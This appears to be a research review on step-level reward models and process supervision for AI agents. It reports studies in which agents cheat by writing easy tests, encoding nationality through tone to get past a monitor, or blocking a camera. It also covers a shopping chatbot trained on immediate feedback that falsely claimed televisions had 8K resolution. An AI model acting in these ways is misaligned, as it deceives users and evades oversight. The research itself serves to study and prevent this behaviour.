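Checking that each step is valid may be enough to grade a finished solution, but a rater who helps choose the next step also has to consider whether it makes progress. To score whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied together the model's scores for the steps, and this worked best when they counted neutral steps as good. A few steps that add nothing don't make a finished solution wrong. Progress mattered more in an early phase, when labellers rated alternative next steps and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but led nowhere.

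Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators even more information: the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. Annotators marked the first step with a "major mistake", which meant either that the step was incorrect or that nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The second criterion measures progress only by whether success is still possible, not by how likely it is. With a reference solution at hand, that is close to a question of logic. The researchers then labelled every step before the marked one as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels for 1,560 solutions.

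Their annotators agreed much more when the answer was wrong. On the training problems, which the researchers chose because the model usually got them wrong, pairs of annotators picked the same first mistake 92% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had already removed the annotators who agreed least. The evaluation used only solutions with a correct final answer, and annotators judged whether the reasoning contained any mistake. They agreed 87% of the time, but most of these solutions were sound, so chance would have produced about 80% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915 on the training problems and only 0.34 in the evaluation.

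The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ. Uesato and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a wrong answer usually comes from one fairly clear mistake, whereas a flaw on the way to a right answer is harder to identify. If so, the annotators were reliable partly because they knew from the wrong answer that there was a mistake to find.

In school mathematics, forecasts of whether a solution will reach the right answer can stand in for labels of whether its steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on final answers, and it agreed with human labels of step correctness 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that models find it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer themselves. Developers could therefore hope to get step labels from outcomes alone.

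### Labels from how often continuations succeed

Human labels are slow and expensive, so several groups replaced them with a calculation. They take a solution up to a given step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the known answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, give the formula that two earlier projects, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, had used:

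score of the work up to step t = (continuations from step t that reach the right answer) ÷ (all continuations from step t)

If six of eight continuations from a step succeed, its score is 0.75. The score estimates the chance that one particular model will succeed from that step, and nobody reads the step itself. In the terms used above, the score measures progress, although developers often train a model on these scores and then use that model to check whether steps are valid.

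MiPS used a soft label, the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd used a hard label, which counts a step as correct if even one continuation succeeds. The rationale for hard labels is that a model should not be able to reach the right answer after a real mistake, but models sometimes repair a mistake or succeed by luck. Both labels can be misleading when the continuing model is unreliable, as an invented example shows.

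| Step | Chance that a continuation succeeds | Average soft label | Chance that the hard label is "correct", with eight continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong step in an easy problem, which the model sometimes repairs | 20% | 0.20 | 83% |
| A correct step in a very hard problem | 5% | 0.05 | 34% |

Both kinds of label give the wrong step the higher score. The scores are reasonable forecasts, because the easy problem is more likely to end well, and they mislead only when someone reads them as judgments of the steps.

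Luo and colleagues reduced the computation this method needs. They test the middle of a solution, decide which half contains the first mistake, and repeat the test on that half, rather than testing every step. If each test takes eight continuations, a 64-step solution needs about 48 instead of 512. They collected over 1.5 million labels without human annotators. The search relies on continuations succeeding after correct steps and failing after wrong ones, so if an early test gives the wrong result, the search continues in the wrong half.

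Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had trained step raters on continuation labels with disappointing results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they compared raters trained on labels from three sources: eight continuations per step, a large language model that checked each step, and the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. They tested the raters in two ways. In ProcessBench, a rater must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the success rates on flawed and flawless solutions. In the other test, the rater picks the best of eight solutions and is scored only on whether its choice has the correct final answer.

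| Source of the labels | Labelled samples | Finding errors, school problems | Finding errors, olympiad-level problems | Finding errors, average of four sets | Correct answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

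Continuation labels were best on school problems, which fits what Uesato and colleagues found, but far worse on hard ones, where a correct step often leads to failure. The comparison with the language-model judge is the best controlled, because both sets of labels covered the same solutions. The human labels covered different problems, but still gave the best results with less than a third of the data.

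The order reverses in the last column, where the rater trained on predicted outcomes, which was the worst at finding mistakes, was the best at picking solutions with right answers. These differences are only about a point, and taking the most common of the eight answers did slightly better than all three raters (66.2%). Still, a developer who evaluated step raters only by final answers would have preferred the ones that were worst at judging steps. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that existing step raters often gave their lowest score to the final answer, which suggests that these raters were largely checking results.

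### Current methods

Much of the work since then has tried to reduce errors in continuation labels or replace the labels with ones that take less computation. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a rater trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses the confidence of the model being trained to correct labels that contradict it, and reports gains of up to 27 points in F1.

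*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does not use continuations. It measures how much each step changes the probability a model gives to the correct answer compared with incorrect ones, which cuts time and computation by more than 80%. The score is still a forecast, now of a model's confidence in the answer. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls reward models that estimate the chance of a right answer "value-based", which describes what they measure more accurately than "process". Another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels without a separate labelling stage. It also notes that automatic labels can still be less reliable than the judgments of language models or people. *Unsupervised Process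 Reward Models* (2026) trains step raters with neither step labels nor outcome labels.

Steps are harder to label for agents that use tools than for models that solve equations. To label a coding agent's twentieth step by continuing from it eight times, developers would have to restore the files to their state at that step eight times and let the agent run to the end each time. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), developers have mostly limited such labels to fairly simple tasks with few turns, and the method becomes infeasible in long tasks.

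*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) explains that most step scores in agent training come from comparing the results of groups of attempts. These scores depend only on what followed a step. The paper's own method uses a general-purpose model, without special training, to judge each step and adds the judgment to the usual training signal. The paper also describes AgentPRM, which scores the promise and progress of an agent's steps, and Web-Shepherd, a rater trained on annotated records of website navigation.

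In Emadi's simplified theoretical model, the information a final result gives about an early step shrinks by a constant factor with every step in between. If the factor is 0.85, about 20% of the signal is left after ten steps and about 0.15% after 40. Running more continuations helps only a little because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.25, any number of continuations gives at most as much information as four independent ones. Emadi checked the model on artificial processes and on school mathematics. The results imply that good and bad early steps in a long project may have almost the same measured chance of success, so somebody has to judge the steps directly.

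### MONA: approval without observed results

The method of Farquhar and colleagues, MONA, relies on such judgments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA replaces the last part with a rating:

immediate reward + approval

Approval here means the overseer's forecast of usefulness described earlier. It must not depend on the action's observed effects, so labels based on continuations do not count as approval.

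Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what agents have an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly would earn the agent more reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later state and reward. Under MONA, it includes only the current state and the reward and approval for the current action. A MONA agent gains nothing by writing easy tests now so that its program will pass them later, because the later reward doesn't count towards the earlier action.

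The theorem leaves the agent one incentive to mislead, which is to make a rater believe that an action will turn out well when it won't. The theorem also describes only rewards and doesn't guarantee behaviour, since an agent might cheat for reasons that this training did not create.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small environments, each of which made it possible to cheat over several steps.

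| Environment | The task | How an agent can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a programming problem, then write the program | Write correct tests that almost any program would pass |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it on the basis of the new text | Hide the nationality in the wording |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a small grid, watched by a camera that ends the game when it sees a box go in | Block the camera with a box, then score with both boxes |

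With the same rewards, agents cheated in all three environments under ordinary training and in none under MONA. In test-driven development, the ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the loan data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time, so agents could score higher by using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of it. Agents trained without MONA learned to convey it by tone. One described a Welsh teacher's finances fairly neutrally and gave the same figures for an otherwise identical English teacher in a more doubtful tone. Its scores were higher than was possible without using nationality, and they fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the application. MONA agents reached roughly the best score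 possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to their scores.

These results are good evidence that the short horizon prevents cheating, but weaker evidence about the effect of approval. In the programming task, a language model scored each test for validity and correctness. Farquhar and colleagues count these scores as approval because tests matter only for the program that comes later, but the scoring model did not have to predict how useful the tests would be. In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded agents for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, so the rating can't have had much effect on them.

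### Noisy approval and approval based on results

Only Camera Dropbox used a real estimate of future usefulness, which the researchers calculated instead of asking a rater. They worked out how valuable each position was for an agent that behaved as intended, used these values as approval, and added random errors of different sizes. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly. As the errors grew, agents had to count rewards further ahead to do the task well, but this also made them more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, there was some intermediate number of steps at which agents did well without cheating.

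This is encouraging, although a developer would have to find that horizon without knowing in advance what cheating looks like. The experiment also tested only random errors, whereas human raters may share the same errors, for example if they all favour plans that look likely to succeed.

The researchers then let approval depend on results. In the loan task, they gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of a model, which made the decision, and they used the outcome as approval for the rewriting. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed model responded to that tone. The cheating returned even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time.

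Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible kinds of approval from safest to least safe. In the safest kind, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves of an action if it would help her. In a slightly less restrictive kind, she forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The researchers expect this will often be the right choice. Next, she can hand the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. The remaining kinds base approval on the results after the overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality, the AI finishes it in a simulation, or the AI finishes it in reality. The last of these is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

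In the prediction market, a better forecast can lead to a worse rating. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would do well, even though she wanted something other than the result being measured. She avoids this only if her approval depends on whether she herself can see why the plan is good.

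Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. One model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, ordinary training ended with 91.5% cheating and MONA with none. With Heath's best learned rater, the agent also never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task, doing it as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with calculated approval. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so the absence of cheating may mean only that the agents had not learned enough to cheat.

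### Good strategies that overseers do not understand

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of relying on approval with the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game they understood that it had been brilliant. A rater asked about validity would have accepted the move because it was legal, but one asked about progress or approval would probably have marked it down. Her forecast would have fairly reflected what experts then knew about Go. An agent trained on such ratings would have found the move difficult or impossible to learn.

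AlphaGo could learn from the outcomes of its games because the rules of Go determine who has won. In a similar example from Uesato and colleagues, a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by rewarding low power consumption and small area, while rating the individual steps would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

When the measure of success may be wrong, a puzzling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the measure's flaws, and an overseer may not be able to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy, which Farquhar and colleagues consider worthwhile mainly when the measured results are imperfect and people can't be sure of recognising a bad step.

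## What the human findings predict about step raters

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who label steps for AI training rate the step itself or the result they expect. Such a test would show raters the same step, vary what they know or expect about the final result, and compare their scores. The closest study had 195 people grade whole solutions to school mathematics problems. Researchers have more often tested models that rate steps, but models may err for different reasons than people do.

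The research on people supports five predictions about human step raters, some much more directly than others.

### Two equally sound steps

A small invented example shows how a predicted outcome could distort ratings. Suppose a rater scores each step by this rule:

rating = soundness + 0.5 × predicted success

Soundness, from 0 to 1, measures how good a step is on its merits. Predicted success is the rater's estimate of the chance that the project succeeds. Suppose a coding agent can take either of two steps, both with a soundness of 0.5. One uses an unfamiliar technique and leads to success 70% of the time, but raters estimate 30%. The other is familiar and leads to success 50% of the time, but raters estimate 60%.

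| Step | Real chance of success | Predicted chance | Rating | Rating with an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 70% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Familiar | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Training on these ratings would teach the agent to prefer the step that fails more often. Accurate forecasts would reverse the order.

Both steps should get 0.5 if developers ask only whether a step is valid, but if they ask for approval, the ratings made with an accurate forecast are correct. Nobody has measured how much weight step raters give to predicted success, so the 0.5 is only an illustration.

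### Telling raters to ignore expected success

A developer who wants raters to judge only a step's soundness might tell them to disregard the project's prospects. This will probably weaken the influence of their forecasts but not remove it. Baron and Hershey's participants still rated decisions higher after good results even when they agreed that results should not count, and warnings have done little to reduce hindsight bias.

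These findings are only moderately direct evidence about step raters, because the people in the experiments had read a result, whereas a step rater has only her own expectation of one. An expectation may be easier to set aside than a known result, such as a patient's death. But it may also be harder to control. A hospital can hide an outcome from its reviewers, while a developer can only remove some of the cues that shape a rater's expectation, such as the agent's name and past record. The closest evidence on expected results, from Lewis and Simmons, concerns people's own choices, not their ratings of someone else's.

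Reducing the weight on predicted success without removing it may not be enough. If the instruction cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the unfamiliar step would score 0.53 and the familiar one 0.56. The familiar step would still win, because any positive weight favors the step with the higher predicted success when the two are equally sound. But the unfamiliar step would now need a soundness lead of just over 0.03 to win, instead of just over 0.15.

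Some model judges also fail to follow an instruction to ignore something. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested 15 models that compare two answers. Eight were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The instructions told every model to ignore the order of the answers. All eight decision models still changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, in one case 24 in 100 more than chance. Five general language models from 2026 changed at most 6 in 100 more than chance. The study didn't test the models without the instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helped. The order of two answers is also a much simpler distraction than a forecast.

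An experiment could test the prediction on people. Raters would score one step of an agent's work after reading that either a reliable or an unreliable team will finish the project, though the team has no bearing on whether the step is sound. Half of the raters would also read an instruction to ignore the project's prospects. The prediction would be wrong if the team affected the other raters' scores but not the scores of those who read the instruction. The experiment would need many raters, because a small study could easily miss a small remaining difference in scores.

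### Forecast errors that raters share

A bad forecast can distort the score of a rater who judges a step before seeing the result, much as luck distorts the score of a rater who knows the result. But the two kinds of error behave differently when developers collect many ratings.

Suppose raters score the two steps after seeing the result, using the same rule but counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The unfamiliar step gets 1.0 when it succeeds and 0.5 when it fails. Each of these ratings is badly off, but over many attempts they average 0.85, and those for the familiar step average 0.75, which are the ratings accurate forecasts would give. Ratings based on the mistaken forecasts stay at 0.65 and 0.80 however often the agent tries the steps. So on a large set of comparable attempts, raters with outcome bias could do less damage than raters with poor foresight, provided that the recorded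 results are genuine. The case for process supervision starts from the worry that recorded results may not be genuine.

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If each rater's forecast has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n raters is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If a single rater's typical error is 20 percentage points, averaging 25 raters with independent errors would reduce it to 4. If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 would reduce it only to about 14, and averaging a thousand would hardly reduce it further.

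Forecast error replaces luck in step ratings almost by definition, but how much of that error human raters share is an empirical question. There is reason to expect that they share a lot of it, because the shortcuts that Kahneman and others describe lead most people to the same wrong answer, as in the Linda problem. Raters who find it hard to picture an unfamiliar technique working would probably all underrate it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that working conditions shift raters' judgments during labelling and that the distortion survives into the trained model. It proposes ways to audit for this.

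Model raters share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models grading answers against written criteria, examined the 84 wrong gradings in which the decision model Jev had been most confident. Language models repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), against about 50% expected if their errors were independent. These were hand-picked cases, and when several models confidently disagree with the reference grade, the grade itself may be wrong. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess over the rate expected from independent errors was smaller, between 9 and 34 percentage points depending on the set of gradings. Lukassen and colleagues similarly found that decision models and recent language models changed their verdicts on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.95).

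A panel of such raters can therefore agree and still be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority voting did not reliably improve model judges, because their votes were not independent. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared agreement among models with whether their corrections worked. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs by AI agents and asked each model to correct one action. They then restored the run to that point, made the correction and let the agent continue. GPT-6 Astra picked the same step as most other models in 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at choosing corrections that worked, though the differences in repair were too small to rank the models reliably. Agreement was still informative, since corrections at the most popular step raised the success rate by 48 points on average,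 compared with 31 for corrections elsewhere.

Developers can avoid some of these forecast errors by measuring success. *StepWiser* (2025) uses continuation labels like those described earlier, and also tries rewarding the change in the score from one step to the next. This would remove the undeserved credit that Lewis and Simmons found, because a step would get no reward if success was already likely and the step didn't change that. However, the labels would then reflect the weaknesses of the model that finishes the work instead of the raters' errors.

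Researchers could test the prediction about people by asking raters to forecast each step's success in writing, then running each step many times. If the average forecast were as accurate for unfamiliar steps as for familiar ones, the worry about shared errors would be unfounded.

### Raters who know how the work ended

Some raters see more than the step, like the labellers in the work of Lightman and colleagues, who had the final answers. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a model coach reviews every step of a customer-service agent and has access to the correct actions and the criteria for the final reward. It is told to fail a step only for the few errors that affect the outcome, and to pass it when in doubt. In *DENSE* (2026), a model scores all the actions in a finished run together. If an action looked reasonable but later events made it redundant or undid it, the model must label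 it accordingly.

A rater who follows instructions like these is not making a mistake, because the developers have made the outcome part of the standard, but the ratings no longer measure decision quality. The human findings also predict that raters who know the outcome will mark sound steps down after a failure and excuse flawed ones after a success, even without such instructions. This is the most direct of the five inferences, because a step rater who knows the result is in the same position as the anaesthesiologists who approved of identical care less often when the injury was permanent.

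Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, come closest to testing this on people. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning but kept the right answer, by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, removing a fact from the problem or replacing the argument with a circular one. Each of the 195 participants, recruited online, graded nine solutions from 0 to 3 and solved three problems. The study counted a grade as accurate if it was 3 for a flawless solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

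| Solution | Accurate grades by people |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 83.1% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 74.5% |

People missed flaws about six percentage points more often when the answer was right. This fits outcome bias, but the comparison is loose because the flaws in the wrong-answer solutions came from a language model and were of a different kind. People did little better than chance when a step was missing, perhaps because many did not consider that a fault. The graders also had no answer key, so those who did not solve a problem could not know whether its answer was right. Labellers who receive the answer might show a larger effect.

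The nine models in the study were much worse at grading flawed solutions with right answers than their other scores would suggest. Each solved at least 94.7% of the problems and accurately graded at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. On the flawed solutions with right answers, accuracy was only 25.2% for OpenAI's older model o1 and 51.6% for GPT-5, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 83.4%. One problem asks how many trucks Jeff has if he owns 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution asserts in invented jargon that the number must be 20, without deriving it. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it does not contain.

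Sun and colleagues then took flawed solutions that four openly available models had accepted and changed only the answer, as Baron and Hershey had changed only the result. They replaced the final number with the next whole number, and the models now rejected between 51% and 87% of the solutions. A lower grade was reasonable because a wrong final number is itself a fault, but the flawed reasoning was the same in both versions. Models trained specifically to rate steps failed in similar ways.

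Showing two solutions side by side may reduce this error. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 pairs of solutions that both reached the right answer, and put a logical error into the better one. The probability that the typical decision model gave to this solution being better then fell by 0.83. The models could not use the answer to choose between the solutions because it was the same in both. The inserted errors may also have been more obvious than those in the other study.

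Removing the answer also has a drawback, since *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that reference answers and other added material improve model judges on complex tasks, though they also bias them. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) deliberately uses this effect. A model that draws lessons from an agent's behaviour treats the behaviour as an error if the run is labelled "fail" and as an example to follow if the run is labelled "pass". Both treatments can be correct, because the researchers pair the "pass" label with a new task that the behaviour did accomplish.

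How raters use the ending may depend on the question they are asked. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Jev score an agent's actions in a text-based household game, with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. Jev saw the whole run but not the label marking it as a success or failure.

| Kind of action | Score for "will the task succeed?" | Score for "did this action help?" |
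|---|---|---|
| Completed part of the task | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changed nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

When the question was about success, useless actions scored almost as high as useful ones, because all the actions in a run share the same ending. Liu and colleagues then used the scores to train a small language model. With rewards for final results alone, it completed 72.8% of the tasks. Adding the scores for whether each action had helped raised this to 82.9%, but adding the scores for success lowered it to 69.3%. When Jev saw the run only up to the action being scored, the scores from the two questions worked about equally well in training.

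The experiment supports part of the prediction, since a rater who knows how the run ended and focuses on success learns little about the step. It also shows that later steps can be useful evidence. For example, putting a cold mug on the table looks like progress until the run ends with the task incomplete. Jev's average score for certain early actions rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it could see what followed, but this is less informative because all of these actions came from successful runs, so outcome bias would produce the same increase.

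Canale and Soulis measured more directly how much it helps to know the outcome. Their agents did simulated office work for an online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. In one condition, a model read the whole record of a failed run, knew that it had failed and corrected one action. In the other, a supervising model followed the run as it happened, without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as sending a refund. The score is how many percentage points the correction added to the agent's success rate, compared with repeating the original action at the same point. Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failed runs.

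| Model | Diagnosing afterwards | Supervising live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant, and with margins of about 10 points, the study could have missed moderate gaps for the others. As a live supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened early and mostly made the agent read another document. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it would later name as the mistake, so the agent could still make that mistake. An evaluator who found the decisive error afterwards and blamed the supervisor for missing it would overestimate how visible the error had been.

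The experiment tests who can find a correction that works, not who scores fairly, so it is indirect evidence about rating. It also gives some reason to think that runs can be judged before they end, because the five live supervisors intervened in almost all of the failing runs but in only 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed.

The cleanest test of this prediction would be to repeat the labelling by Lightman and colleagues, hide the final answers from half of the labellers, and have experts decide which steps were correct. If seeing the answers made none of the labels worse, step raters would be an exception to the human findings.

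### Process rules on complex and unfamiliar tasks

Developers can also give raters rules for a good step, such as "prefer small changes" or "run the tests first". Accountability research suggests that such rules help least on complex and novel tasks. In the phone experiments, process accountability stopped helping once the cues interacted. In the forecasting tournament, people held to a well-tested method fell behind. The meta-analysis that sorted tasks by complexity supports this only weakly.

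"Prefer small changes" is good advice for most bugs, because small changes are easier to check. But in the invoice project, the shop has four rounding rules that can contradict each other, so a series of small patches may leave more inconsistencies than one larger rewrite. Whether a small change is good depends on the rest of the module, just as the appeal of a small phone depended on its colour.

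This is the least direct of the five inferences. The experiments held people to a standard and measured how well they performed. A step rater applies a standard to another's work, so the closest counterpart to the accountable person is the agent that learns from the ratings. The experiments also compared two kinds of accountability, whereas a developer may combine rules with checks on results.

A rule for assigning blame can transfer badly from one setting to another. Always blaming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time on existing collections of failed agent runs, according to work that Canale and Soulis cite. But when they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step in their own simulation, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

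In the household game, however, step ratings helped most on tasks in which one part had to come before another, such as heating the mug before putting it on the table. The model trained on ratings of whether each action had helped completed 86.8% of these tasks, 7 to 16 percentage points more than models trained on the other kinds of ratings. So step ratings can work even when the parts of a task interact. But Jev judged each action in light of the whole run rather than by a fixed rule.

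A fair test of the prediction would be to train copies of one agent on ratings from two groups, one using a checklist and the other only its own judgment, and then compare the copies on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The prediction would be wrong if the checklist helped as much on unfamiliar, complex tasks as on familiar ones.

### When the rated system influences the forecast

A rater's forecast depends on what she has read, and the system she is rating has usually written much of it. An agent can describe in detail how well its plan will work, and the research on explanation and imagination suggests that such a description would make success seem more likely even if it contained no new facts. Training makes this problem worse, because an agent that receives higher ratings for promising descriptions will learn to write them, whether or not it intends to mislead.

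Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied the problem with shopping assistants. They distinguish two ways to estimate how much a conversation has helped a user:

- The foresight value is the benefit that the user expects, given what she believes after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the expected benefit according to a model of the world that has not read the conversation.

The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the assistant's words do not affect the second estimate. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate, since the world model's errors do not depend on what the assistant said.

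In the experiments, a chatbot could see a table with the price and features of three products, and the user could see only part of it. The user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. During training, a larger language model played the user, decided what to buy and indicated which of two conversations it preferred. It gave this feedback straight after the decision in one version, and after learning a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, in the other.

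The researchers compared satisfaction with true utility, a measure of how good the purchase was. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that does not meet the requirement scores −1. For a suitable product, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product is $400 scores 0.8.

When feedback came straight after the decision, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the products met the requirement.

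Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. The participants chatted about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
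|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost identical first ratings, so they could not tell the misleading one from the more honest one until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

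Outcome knowledge helps here, although it distorts judgment in many of the human experiments, because the situations differ in two ways. First, the chatbot knew the products' features and the user did not, so the outcome revealed what Baron and Hershey call actor information. Second, the outcome involved no luck. The television either had 8K resolution or did not when the chatbot described it, so a bad result was fair evidence of a bad answer. If some televisions had broken in the post, users judging by results would also have penalised honest chatbots for bad luck.

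Outcomes are useful to raters only if the rated system cannot improperly influence them. In the MONA experiments, cheating returned when the agent's wording could sway the model whose decisions determined the agent's approval. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot's words could affect what the user bought but not the product's features. A developer who wants to show raters simulated outcomes therefore has to keep the agent's text away from whatever produces those outcomes.

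The study is strong evidence that a system can learn to influence forecasts, but less direct evidence about step raters. A language model gave the training feedback, the chatbots were small, and the users were judging a service they had received, not one step in a long project. A trained rater who can open the files may be harder to mislead than a shopper who can't see the specifications. A developer could check whether step raters are being misled by comparing their forecasts with measured success rates throughout training. The prediction would be wrong if the forecasts did not become more optimistic relative to the results as training went on.

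### How step rating differs from the laboratory

Unlike students rating their first medical case, step raters are selected and trained by developers. Each also rates hundreds of steps with different outcomes, which may help them judge a step separately from its outcome. Their biases should therefore be smaller than in the laboratory, but are unlikely to disappear, since experienced anaesthesiologists and professional coaches also showed outcome bias.

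Raters can also check many steps, for example by redoing a calculation or running a program, whereas Baron and Hershey's participants could not examine the patient. Ferguson's coaches relied more on the result when they had less objective evidence, so predicted outcomes should influence ratings least for arithmetic and most for plans, such as the proposal to rewrite the billing module. Process supervision of long projects depends heavily on ratings of plans.

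Optimising against the rater makes the problem worse because training favours the steps with the highest ratings, and these will often be steps that raters have overestimated. In an experiment, the decisions do not change in response to the ratings, so overrating some and underrating others does little harm on average.

Suppose an agent tries 100 steps that are equally sound (0.5) and equally likely to succeed (50%). The rater's forecasts are correct on average, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. An accurate rater would give every step 0.75. The highest of the 100 forecasts will be about 25 points too high, so that step gets about 0.88, and training reinforces it although it is no better than the rest. Averaging 25 raters would reduce the highest rating to about 0.78 if their errors were independent, or about 0.84 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.
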